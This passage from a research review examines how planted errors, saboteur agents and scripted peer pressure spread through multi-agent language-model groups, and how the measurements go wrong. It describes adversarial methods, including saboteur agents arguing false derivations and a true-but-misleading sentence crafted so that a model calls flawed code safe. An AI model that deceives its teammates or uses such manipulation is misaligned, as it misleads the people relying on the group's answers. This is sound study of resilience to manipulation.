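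*Should we be going MAD?* (2023) reports several debate statistics, including how often an agent changed its answer during a debate and how often other agents "bullied" it into changing. The rate of changed answers is roughly the opposite of stability, but it covers the whole debate rather than consecutive rounds.

### Counting dialogues instead of agents

The three agents in a dialogue read the same messages, and once the carrier has persuaded one of them, that agent may persuade the others. Their answers are therefore not independent, and treating the 60 agents as 60 independent trials will make the result look more precise than it is.

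Statisticians estimate the loss with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of agents in each dialogue, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how similar their answers are. It is 0 if agents in the same dialogue are no more alike than agents in different ones, and 1 if they always give the same answer. With the round-5 pattern described above, ρ is about 0.39 and the design effect is about 1.8, so the 60 agents carry as much information as roughly 34 independent ones. For the final persistence of 20%, the 95% Wilson interval (a margin of error for proportions that works for small samples) is 12 to 32% if the agents are independent and about 10 to 36% after adjusting for the design effect.

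The recovery rate already uses dialogues as its unit, but it covers only 14. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 67%, which is too wide to show whether the group usually recovers. An experimenter would need about 94 dialogues that adopted the error to estimate a rate near 43% to within 10 percentage points. If 70% of dialogues adopt the error, as in the example, the experimenter would have to run about 134.

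The correction can be much larger when researchers score many turns of one conversation. Giovanny and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.61 between the 11 scored turns, which gives a design effect of 7.1. The 5,500 turns they scored for each model therefore provide about as much information as 775 independent turns, so the researchers compared the models by conversation. Even the 500 conversations per model may overstate the evidence. They include ten runs of each combination of ten topics and five ways of presenting the false claim, and many of those runs may have been nearly identical because the researchers set the models' randomness to zero.

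### Asserting an error and mentioning it

All these measures depend on deciding whether an agent holds the error. On a maths problem or a multiple-choice question, a program can read the final answer. Ordinary discussion is harder to score. In the treasure-chest problem from the first section, the right total was 595. If a carrier plants 560, the other agents might respond in any of these ways:

| Statement | Mentions 560 | Asserts 560 | Rejects 560 |
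|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 560. | yes | yes | no |
| 560 is wrong; the total is 595. | yes | no | yes |
| We now have two totals, 560 and 595. | yes | no | no |
| The total is 595. | no | no | no |

A keyword search for "560" would flag the first three statements and miss an agent that wrote "five hundred and sixty". A language model judge can detect paraphrases, but it will also flag the second and third statements if instructed to flag anything that conflicts with the right answer.

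A result can reverse depending on whether a study counts the articles that contain a false claim or the articles that endorse it. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 wrote short articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false reports. In one version, the models' earlier articles were reused as source material, and in the other, outside reports replaced them. By the last round, reusing the articles had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points but lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points. More articles repeated the claim, but fewer presented it as true, or at least more attributed it to somebody else. These differences are small. Each version had 96 final articles (twelve facts, four models and two writers), so the changes amount to seven and eight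 articles.

Liu's main measure falls between mentioning and endorsing. It counts a false claim that an article contains and does not explicitly reject:

unrejected presence = P × (1 − R)

P is 1 if the complete claim appears and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the article rejects the claim and 0 otherwise. In the table above, the first and third statements would count. This measure is useful for a group's final report, because a report that gives two totals without choosing between them hasn't adopted the error but still passes it on to the reader. When measuring whether an agent has adopted the error, only the first statement should count.

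### The travel-planning re-score

The holiday-planning experiment produced its main finding because the judge marked agents down for reporting a teammate's mistake. The experiment's author, Carson Rodrigues, later re-scored the agents' messages and withdrew the finding in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

Rodrigues tested whether broadcasting messages among agents spread errors. A planner, an advisor and a booking agent prepared a trip in six steps, and the booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another, called full broadcast, each agent received everything the other two wrote. GPT-4o-mini compared eight messages from each trial with six facts: the destination, arrival airport, dates, budget, weather and length of the trip. It was told to flag a fact whenever any statement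 in the message was incompatible with it.

In July 2026 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the judge flagged 28.9% of facts without messages and 55.4% with full broadcast. Rodrigues took this increase as evidence that one agent's error was contaminating the others. A June 2026 preprint had made the same claim about earlier runs, in which the rate rose from 49.2% to 65.8%. Those runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them.

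Rodrigues read the July messages and found that most of the planner's and advisor's statements about the wrong city were reports of what the booking agent had said. A planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has detected the error, but the judge would flag that message.

For the October 2026 re-score, Rodrigues used three judges from different companies: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They labelled each fact in 1,832 messages as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. A label stood if at least two judges chose it. Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan before the judging began, but in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the date. In the plan, Rodrigues expected a smaller increase of 7 or 8 points to remain.

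| Share of facts, Haiku 4.5 agents | No messages (25 trials) | Full broadcast (10 trials) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| Wrong value mentioned, new judges | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |

The new judges reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value. When he counted only assertions, there was no increase. The 95% interval for that change runs from −4.6 to +0.4 points, so the data don't establish a decrease either. The planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the scored broadcast messages. The judges found that 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to someone else, one gave the right destination, and none asserted the wrong one. With Llama-3.3-70B agents, 2 of 40 such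 messages asserted the wrong destination.

A short calculation shows how a group that never believes the error can get such a bad score. The planner and the advisor wrote 5 of the 8 scored messages in each trial, and a wrong destination also brings a wrong airport, which makes 2 of the 6 facts. If both agents reported the booking agent's mistake in every message and never accepted it, the score would worsen by

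5/8 × 2/6 = 20.8 points.

On those two facts, the agents' reports of the mistake added 20.4 points. A designer who used this score to choose how agents communicate would favour the method in which they don't report each other's mistakes.

The judge made the same error even when the agents exchanged no messages. It flagged the trip length in all of the planner's messages, although the planner stated a wrong length in only 5% of them. In 92%, the planner reported that its data covered only part of the trip.

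The corrected result is limited because it comes from ten broadcast trials in one experimental system, with agents instructed to point out discrepancies. In November 2026 Rodrigues ran 40 new trials for each condition, again with Haiku 4.5 agents but with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. With the original instructions, broadcasting lowered the share of wrong assertions by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree on each one, but raised it by 1.6 points if either judge's label was enough. Both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the effect depends on how Rodrigues combined the judges' labels. When he removed the requests to point out conflicts, wrong assertions fell under both rules, and the agents still attributed more wrong values under broadcast.

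The pattern was clearer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. In 16 trials per condition, broadcasting lowered the share of wrong assertions from 15.6% to 1.8% according to one judge and from 21.2% to 4.7% according to another, while mentions of wrong values rose by 23 and 19 points. Under the original scoring method, this large improvement would have looked like a large deterioration. However, both judges were Claude models, and one was the same model as the agents.

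### How far to trust the judge

Agreement among judges does not prove that their labels are sound, although researchers often report it as evidence. Judges can all be wrong, or can agree on the answer to a different question. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three October judges had a kappa of 0.763 on whether a message asserted a wrong value. When Rodrigues compared the new labels with the original judge's flags, kappa was 0.708 for mentions and between 0.355 and 0.414 for assertions, depending on the judge. The original judge was fairly consistent in flagging mentions, as its instructions had asked, so it was a mistake to call the result a rate of hallucination.

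Technical failures can also look like findings. As a judge, Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out its reasoning before its labels and hit the reply length limit. With one rewording of the instructions, 442 of its 648 replies had at least one fact that the program couldn't read. Rodrigues had decided in advance to count such facts as not flagged. As a result, mentions of wrong values seemed to fall by 6.8 points under broadcast, whereas the same judge had found a rise of 12.9 points with the original wording. Nilayam and colleagues instead exclude unreadable answers. This avoids counting them as clean, but it can still bias the result if agents give more of them in one condition than in the other.

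The information given to the judge also matters. The three October judges weren't told which condition a message came from. In the experiments by Giovanny and colleagues, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the type of manipulation along with each response, so its labels might partly reflect the manipulation type rather than the response alone.

Only people can check whether the labels match a human reading, and few of these studies have checked thoroughly. Giovanny and colleagues had an expert review 120 of their 22,500 turns. The expert corrected 16 severity scores but none of the adoption labels. This is good evidence for the adoption labels, but weaker than perfect agreement suggests, because the true error rate could still be about 2.5% with no mistakes in 120 turns. The expert was also correcting existing labels, and people may be more likely to accept a label they are shown than to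 choose the same one themselves.

Rodrigues set aside 120 messages for a human to label without help from a model, but those labels are still pending, so the finding that no Haiku planner or advisor asserted the wrong destination relies only on language models' judgements. These judges can detect wrong assertions, since the asserted share was 12 points higher in runs with planted errors than in clean runs. But 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values, so the comparison doesn't show that the judges would detect an honest agent adopting those values without comment.

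Some messages would be hard for human raters to classify too. One planner wrote "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)" in its trip summary. The judges classed this as attribution, but a travel agent given that summary might well book Lisbon. An earlier reading of the 50 broadcast messages found six, including this one, that weren't plainly reports. If all six count as assertions, the effect of broadcasting on wrong assertions changes from −2.1 to +0.4 points, still far below the original 26.5.

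## One model facing scripted peers

Experimenters can avoid most of these scoring problems by testing one honest agent at a time on multiple-choice questions. The model first answers alone. The experimenter then shows it scripted answers from invented peers and asks the question again. In an early example from *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model correctly answered "Peterhouse" but switched to "King's College" after reading that a majority had chosen it.

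The design copies experiments from the 1950s by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a person judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The experimenter can set how many peers are wrong and what they say while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The test isolates the moment when an honest agent reads a planted error and either keeps or changes its own answer.

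### Misleading a model and correcting it

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, exam questions and common misconceptions. Each model saw short answers from six named peers, such as "I go with (B)", while its own first answer stayed in the conversation. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong answer.

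| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all wrong | Change in points | Beneficial revision, mixed → all right | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | +91.4 | 55.6% → 98.2% | +42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | +61.8 | 44.0% → 59.0% | +15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | +9.6 | 24.4% → 39.9% | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | +7.9 | 3.2% → 5.0% | +1.8 |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | +47.3 | 32.7% → 51.5% | +18.8 |

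The researchers conclude that peers mislead a model much more easily than they correct it. However, their baseline, the mixed condition, already favours the right answer. Making all six peers wrong changes the vote much more than making them all right, because their wrong answer goes from at most one vote to six, while the right answer goes from three to six. Mixed peers had also corrected more than half of Qwen's wrong answers, which left less room for improvement. Without subtracting the baseline, the overall rates are 62.9% and 51.5%, a far smaller gap. Qwen was about equally easy to move in both directions, and Mistral's beneficial revisions rose by more than its harmful ones.

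In a larger experiment, by contrast, models switched to their peers' answer more often when the peers were right than when they were wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, each facing four peers who all gave the same answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models adopted the peers' wrong answer on 22.8% of the questions they had got right alone. When the peers were right, models corrected 59.1% of their own wrong answers. The two rates were 54.8% and 70.0% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0% and 95.1% on SimpleQA (short factual questions without listed options).

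The results may disagree partly because Hussain and Nielbo's printed prompt omits the model's first answer, so it contains no earlier mistake for the model to repeat. They also used larger models and mostly different questions. In both experiments, the questions a model got wrong alone were probably harder for it than those it got right, so the two directions aren't fully comparable.

Some of the overturned answers must have been lucky guesses. To reduce their influence, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at right answers that a model had kept when facing a single wrong peer. On MMLU, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers, compared with 73.4% of the other right answers. Agreement among wrong peers can therefore overturn answers that a model probably knew, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

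### Why the model switches

A model might change its answer because it defers to the peers, or just because their answer appears repeatedly in its prompt. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these explanations by presenting the same wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Across six open models, the models gave up a correct answer 66.5% of the time under this condition, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked again. Attributing the answer to a panel of experts raised the rate, but minimal labels identifying the speakers as people didn't reliably raise it. Attributing a revision to peer pressure therefore requires a control with the same text but no speaker.

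The number of wrong peers matters too. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer turned 11.2% of models' right answers on MMLU into wrong ones, and four wrong peers turned 22.8%. When one of the four gave the right answer instead, the rate fell to 15.3%. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer had no clear effect on how often models kept their right answers. An honest agent that still holds the right answer could therefore help another member of its group keep it, but disagreement alone may not.

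Peers who said they were absolutely certain were less persuasive than peers who simply stated the answer (18.6% compared with 22.8%). Peers who added that their answer "aligns with the standard interpretation" were slightly more persuasive, at 24.9%, although this phrase contains no information about the question.

When Qu and colleagues gave one peer a title without changing any votes, harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers rose only from 62.9% to 65.0%. They found a larger effect when they varied the number of peers with titles such as "research director". Models moved towards the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when there were five of them than when there was one. But all the untitled peers gave the opposite answer, so each added title also moved a vote to the titled peers' side, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority.

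### False memories in ManBench

In ManBench, the scripted peers give arguments as well as answers. Xu and colleagues named it after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. They tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks, ranging from general knowledge to spotting translation errors.

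Each model went through five protocols. It first answered alone. It then faced a plain group, whose members all argued for the same wrong answer, and a group with roles, whose members added false details, claimed expertise or pretended to be persuaded. In the other two protocols, the model answered again without the conversation, using only a short written summary of what it was supposed to remember.

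The table shows how often some of the models lost an answer they had got right alone.

| Model | Plain group, immediate answer | Plain group, answer from summary | Group with roles, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

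The models often gave up right answers even on easy questions. On general knowledge, they were wrong only 9.4% of the time alone, but the plain group overturned 48.1% of their right answers. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as badly as the 8-billion-parameter one.

Twelve of the 13 models lost fewer right answers when they worked from the summary after the plain-group discussion. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the false memory fading. But the summary-writing prompt printed in their paper also includes an instruction to argue for the wrong answer, so it isn't clear that the tested model wrote its own memory.

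The summary results for the group with roles are unreliable. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost 1.67% of its right answers in this protocol. When it worked alone, it got 17.63% of questions wrong, so its error rate in the group could be at most 19%, but they report 39.33%. The figures for nine other models are inconsistent in the same way in this protocol, but none are in the other three protocols. Unless the two sets of figures cover different questions, at least one set must be wrong.

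Xu and colleagues also varied the number of peers, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the plain group, the models lost about 37% of their right answers when facing one peer and 56% when facing seven, after which the loss levelled off. When the peers had roles, the effect peaked at six peers, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they had alone. The researchers suggest that a large, coordinated group made the models suspicious. But the mix of roles and the length of the prompt changed along with the number of peers, so this explanation is still a guess.

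### Blocking only the harmful revisions

Prompts that reduce harmful revisions mostly reduce beneficial ones too. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider the whole conversation before settling on an answer, harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but beneficial revision under unanimous right peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five methods that required an immediate answer. On MMLU, the strongest preserved 7.9 points of right answers but lost 15.3 points of corrections. One of the five was a prompt they had written to avoid this trade-off.

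*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) gives a logical reason for this. To recognise a revision as harmful, a filter has to identify the first answer as right, and a model that could do this reliably would hardly need the filter. Any filter that uses only the model's own signals is therefore limited by how well those signals separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Hu also co-wrote two of the papers above, so this work isn't fully independent of them.

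To measure that limit, Hu told four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters how many peers had chosen a different answer. Hu then tested whether the models' confidence, output probabilities or internal activations could distinguish harmful revisions from beneficial ones. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful revision above a random beneficial one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the model and dataset. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's written reasons for switching scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

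A filter with these scores would be imperfect but could still be useful. Suppose a model makes 100 harmful revisions and 50 beneficial ones, for a net loss of 50 correct answers. Ignoring its peers would reduce that loss to zero. Under the bell-curve assumption that Hu uses in a simulation, a filter with an AUROC of 0.86 would block 78% of the harmful revisions and 22% of the beneficial ones, leaving 22 harmful and 39 beneficial revisions, a net gain of 17. A filter with an AUROC of 0.57 would leave about 45 harmful and 27 beneficial revisions, a net loss of 18, so the model would do better to ignore its peers.

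Hu also tried to control revisions by pushing the models' internal activations in a direction associated with right answers. At moderate strengths, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell almost together. At the strongest setting, harmful revisions in Qwen2.5-3B fell further than beneficial ones, to 35% of their original rate compared with 69%. Hu rejects this as a usable way to limit harmful revisions because it still removes so many corrections.

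Recalculating an answer gives a model information that its first answer and its peers' votes don't contain. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to work through each question before answering. In MMLU subjects where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, the models kept their right answers 7.2 points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. In subjects that depend on recall, neither figure clearly changed. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, so the result still needs to be tested on new questions.

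Step-by-step reasoning did worse in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. It reduced harmful revision but also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5%. Their models reasoned both before and after seeing the peers' responses, and the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. The researchers suggest that a model may then keep following its own mistaken argument.

Xu and colleagues had more success against false memories. When they told GPT-4o to start from its own knowledge and demand good reasons for any change, its lost answers with the plain group fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. Telling it instead to examine the peers' motives and tactics reduced them to 26.5%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of resisting false arguments. Its losses to the group with roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%, but it also lost 38.5% of its right answers when the peers were right. Adding examples of accepting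 good advice cut those losses to 1.1%, while losses to the misleading group stayed low, at 21.5%. They report that their defences reduced the effect by 74% on average.

The researchers say that the model trained on both kinds of example can still learn from its peers. But the 1.1% figure only shows that it kept right answers when the peers agreed with them. They don't report its beneficial revision rate, which is how often peers with the right answer corrected its wrong ones.

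### From one model to a group

Hu's best-known claim about groups, that the starting majority decides the outcome, comes from live agents rather than scripted peers. Groups of 6 to 24 agents answered questions and revised their answers three times, without a planted error. When most agents started with the right answer, the final consensus was right on 71 to 100% of TruthfulQA questions, depending on the run. That fell to 0 to 32% when most started with a wrong answer, and adding more agents didn't help.

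The agents in these groups were live, but according to the printed prompts they saw only how many others had chosen each option, sometimes with those agents' average confidence, and no arguments. An agent with the right answer therefore couldn't explain it to the others, and unsurprisingly, correct minorities usually lost. The questions on which most agents began wrong were also harder, so the starting majority may not have caused the whole difference. An experimenter could check this by assigning the starting answers at random.

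Scripted peers leave out even more of what happens in a group. If the model in the Cambridge example had defended "Peterhouse", its peers couldn't have changed their minds or thought of a new reason for "King's College". ManBench's peers give reasons, but these are fixed before the tested model speaks. A live agent that held the error might give it up when another agent objected, or might find a better argument for it, so scripted tests could either overstate or understate how far an error spreads. They measure how often one agent adopts an error, but not whether a group would later recover or reach a false consensus.

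### Results for newer models

Most of these findings come from models released before 2026. Qu and colleagues tested the difference between harmful and beneficial revision only on small models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models in ManBench, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025. Hussain and Nielbo included some 2026 models, with mixed results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B adopted the peers' wrong answer on 3.4% of the MMLU questions it had got right, but on 43.8% of those in SimpleQA. For Gemma 4 26B, the rates were 9.2% and 68.3%, both higher than for the older Gemma 3 27B (8.7% and 57.2%). IBM's Granite 4.1 30B had the highest rates of these four models, at 21.5% and 78.9%.

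*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in ten sentences 100 times, revealing which words it preferred. It then chose between listed words, either alone or after reading that up to ten participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

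With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 points more often when it was one they sometimes wrote themselves. The increase was 30 points for a word they had never written but that was close in meaning to their favourite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. All six models followed this pattern, but the increase for words they sometimes wrote themselves ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten participants had little more influence than five.

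The newest models in these experiments therefore still follow their peers when the suggestion is plausible. But several words could reasonably fill each blank, so the results don't show how often these models would abandon a fact they knew or accept a correction. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its original answer, but they did not test this.

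## Live debates on questions with known answers

When every member of a group is live, honest agents can argue against the planted error, and its carrier can either give up the claim or answer their objections. An agent persuaded by the carrier may also persuade others. It therefore isn't obvious whether a group should discuss a question that one member has wrong or just vote on it.

The evidence seems to conflict. In some experiments, debate led groups to correct their initial wrong answers, but in others it mostly led groups to abandon right ones.

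### Debating compared with voting

Becker and colleagues ran debates among three agents, of which one, two or all three were sincere carriers that had read a false passage. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds and then voted, with up to two more rounds if they tied. The researchers compared each debate with a matched vote, which took the majority of three separate answers with the same exposure to the passage but no discussion.

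Debate and the matched vote did about equally well without false passages. Debate was never clearly better with one misinformed agent, but it was usually better with two or three, by up to 24 percentage points.

| Questions | One agent misinformed | Two or three agents misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Debate 7 to 12 points worse for all three models | Debate better for all three models |
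| Commonsense | No clear gain from debate, and Llama-3.3 9 points worse | Debate better for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, but Llama-3.3 7 to 8 points worse |
| Multi-step factual | No clear gain from debate | Debate better for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, and for Llama-3.3 only with all three misinformed |

The results reverse because voting can't change an agent's answer. If one of three agents is wrong, the other two outvote it, but in a debate it may persuade one of them. If two are wrong, the right answer can't win the vote, and only discussion can correct the group. Debate helped even when all three agents had the passage, probably because the passage didn't fool every agent every time, and an agent that wasn't fooled could argue for the right answer. Some of the gain may have come from extra computation, since a debate used roughly ten times as much text as a matched vote.

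Debate only partly corrected the error. After debating, three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

True information spread more easily than false information in some of these debates. On the commonsense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced 25 to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on the factual questions, and GLM-4.7 showed no gap there.

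The carriers weren't unusually persuasive either. When an honest agent disagreed with a carrier, it switched to the carrier's answer no more often than it switched to an honest peer's answer when those two disagreed. This comparison slightly understates the carrier's persuasiveness, because an honest dissenter usually has the right answer. The carrier caused more errors by disagreeing more often. It differed from a given peer in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for an honest agent, so it had many more chances to change a peer's answer.

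Becker and colleagues also tried adding a verifier, an agent that read the discussion and listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points for Llama-3.3 and GLM-4.7. The verifier reported after the agents had already stated their solutions, and the researchers conclude that a remedy has to be part of the discussion itself.

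### Speaking first and speaking last

The agents spoke in the same order in every round of these debates, and each could read what earlier speakers had said. When the carrier spoke last, honest agents that disagreed with it in one round switched to its answer by the next in 24 to 62% of cases, compared with 0 to 17% when it spoke first.

In an early set of three-agent debates, Becker and colleagues always put the carrier last. Measuring the spread of the error in those debates alone would confuse the effect of position with the effect of the false passage, so the researchers used only debates with randomized positions for the comparison with the matched vote. Even in these, when one agent was misinformed, all three models did better on the moral questions with a final vote than when the last speaker decided. The difference came mainly from debates in which the carrier spoke last.

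The definition of adoption also widens the gap between speaking first and speaking last. Suppose ten honest agents each meet a carrier whose answer would persuade four of them on first reading. If the carrier speaks last in the first round, all ten have already given their own answers, and four switch in the second round, so the adoption rate is 40%. If the carrier speaks first, the same four agree with it in the first round. Only the other six count as disagreeing, and if none of them switches later, the adoption rate is 0%, even though the carrier has persuaded four agents.

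A low rate for carriers that speak first is therefore weak evidence that they do little harm. Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, avoided this problem by setting every agent's initial answer before anyone spoke. In one setup, two agents started with the right answer, and a third, which started with a wrong one, always spoke first. The share of initially correct agents that were still right fell from 100% to about 60% early in the debate, then partly recovered.

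### Interrupting a wrong answer

Kimura and colleagues wanted to let agents interrupt a wrong explanation before it was finished. They used three copies of Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions. To choose the questions, they put each one to the model five times and kept those it got right at least twice and wrong at least twice. The agents started the debate from these saved answers and the reasons the model had given for them. The errors were therefore ones the model makes on its own, and no agent had to be told to argue for a wrong answer.

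The researchers compared three ways of taking turns. In the first, the agents spoke in a fixed order. In the second, each agent rated how urgently it needed to speak, and the one with the highest rating spoke next. The third also used urgency ratings, but revealed each message one sentence at a time, so another agent could interrupt and cut off the rest. Every debate stopped after about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of public discussion, and the majority decided the answer.

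With one wrong agent and two right ones, the groups scored 68.7% with a fixed order, 73.8% when the most urgent agent spoke, and 79.2% with interruptions. With two wrong agents and one right one, they scored 37.2%, 43.7% and 49.5%, respectively.

About half of the improvement over the fixed order came from changing who spoke, because the fixed order always had a wrong agent speak first. Interruptions, the sentence-by-sentence format and the option of staying silent together added 5.4 points in the first setting and 5.8 in the second. With 1,000 questions, gains of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

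But the researchers didn't compare debate with a vote. When two of the three agents start with the right answer, a vote on the starting answers is right every time. All three kinds of debate therefore made these groups worse, and interruptions only reduced the loss from 31.3 points to 20.8. When two agents start with the same wrong answer, a vote is never right, so every kind of debate helped. Becker and colleagues found the same reversal.

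The benefit may not come from the interruptions themselves. In the groups with one wrong agent, an interruption corrected at least one listener 12.2% of the time and misled at least one 5.2% of the time. Completed messages in the same format did about as well, correcting a listener 10.5% of the time and misleading one 3.7% of the time. Late interruptions could also backfire. In the groups with two wrong agents, an interruption early in the debate was usually more likely to succeed if the speaker was right, but after about 300 tokens it was more likely to succeed if the speaker was wrong.

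### Adding a different model

Nilayam and colleagues separated the harm of losing an honest member from the harm of gaining a saboteur by changing only the third member of a group. That member was either another copy of the same model, an honest agent on a different model, or a saboteur on that different model. The table gives the accuracy of the agents on the original model after four rounds of revision.

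| Original model and questions | Third member: another copy | Third member: honest, different model | Third member: saboteur, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school maths | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, turning the honest newcomer (GPT-OSS-120B) into a saboteur lowered accuracy by 49.3 points. Of these, 29.3 were lost help and 20.0 were harm, meaning a fall below the accuracy of three ordinary copies. Lost help accounted for 6.6 of the 6.9 points for GPT-4.1, while harm accounted for 6.9 of the 10.5 points for the small Llama model. Because the researchers ran no groups of two, the harm includes the effect of losing the third copy. That effect is probably small for Llama-3.1-70B, since debate among three copies slightly lowered their accuracy, from 44.3% to 41.8%.

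Nilayam and colleagues prefer their harmful-revision rate, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For Llama-3.1-70B, this rate barely changed, from 89.1% with three copies to 90.0% with this saboteur. But the agents revised far more often with the saboteur, so harmful revisions rose from 11.0% of all answers to 39.8%.

The choice of measure matters for anyone deciding whether to add a model that might be hostile. Let q be the probability that the newcomer is a saboteur. Adding it raises expected accuracy if

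(1 − q) × gain from an honest newcomer > q × harm from a saboteur.

Using their own measure, the researchers calculate that a different model is worth adding to the Llama-3.1-70B group unless q exceeds 98.4%. Using the final accuracies in the table instead lowers this limit to 59% (29.3 ÷ 49.3), and lowers the limit for the small Llama model from 76.5% to 34%.

The gains also don't show that diversity itself helps. GPT-OSS-120B is probably much better at hard maths than Llama-3.1-70B, and a group would benefit from a stronger member even if the two models reasoned alike. The smaller gain for GPT-4.1, which began at about 76%, fits this explanation. A fairer test would add an honest agent running a different model that is no more accurate than the others.

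Replacing one honest agent with a different model seemed to protect a group that already contained a saboteur. With two honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B and a third copy as the saboteur, the flip rate (how often at least one honest agent finished wrong after all had started right) was 30.8%. It fell to 6.1% when GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of the honest copies. Part of the fall could be because GPT-OSS, now one of the two agents counted, is harder to mislead. But if at least one of two Llama agents flips on 30.8% of problems, their average individual flip rate must be at least 15.4%. The remaining Llama agent in the mixed group flipped on at most 6.1%, so it did better too, at least on these slightly different sets of problems. The same reasoning supports a benefit for GPT-4.1 on a set of science questions but is inconclusive on hard maths.

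The saboteur didn't need good arguments. In groups of GPT-4.1, the researchers varied its message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the flip rate ranged from 5.4 to 10.0% with no clear trend. Each version covered only 100 problems, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### One misleading sentence for everyone

Mixing different models gave little protection against error when all the agents had read the same misleading sentence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested teams that combined GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4 on answering medical research questions and finding security flaws in code. They chose cases that all three models had answered correctly, added one sentence that made Luna answer incorrectly, and showed that sentence to the whole team.

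The sentence was designed to be true but misleading. One example from the wider study used a correct note that a piece of code wrote to memory safely. The code had a different flaw, and the model then called it safe. This differs from a planted false claim because an agent that checks the sentence against what it knows will find nothing wrong.

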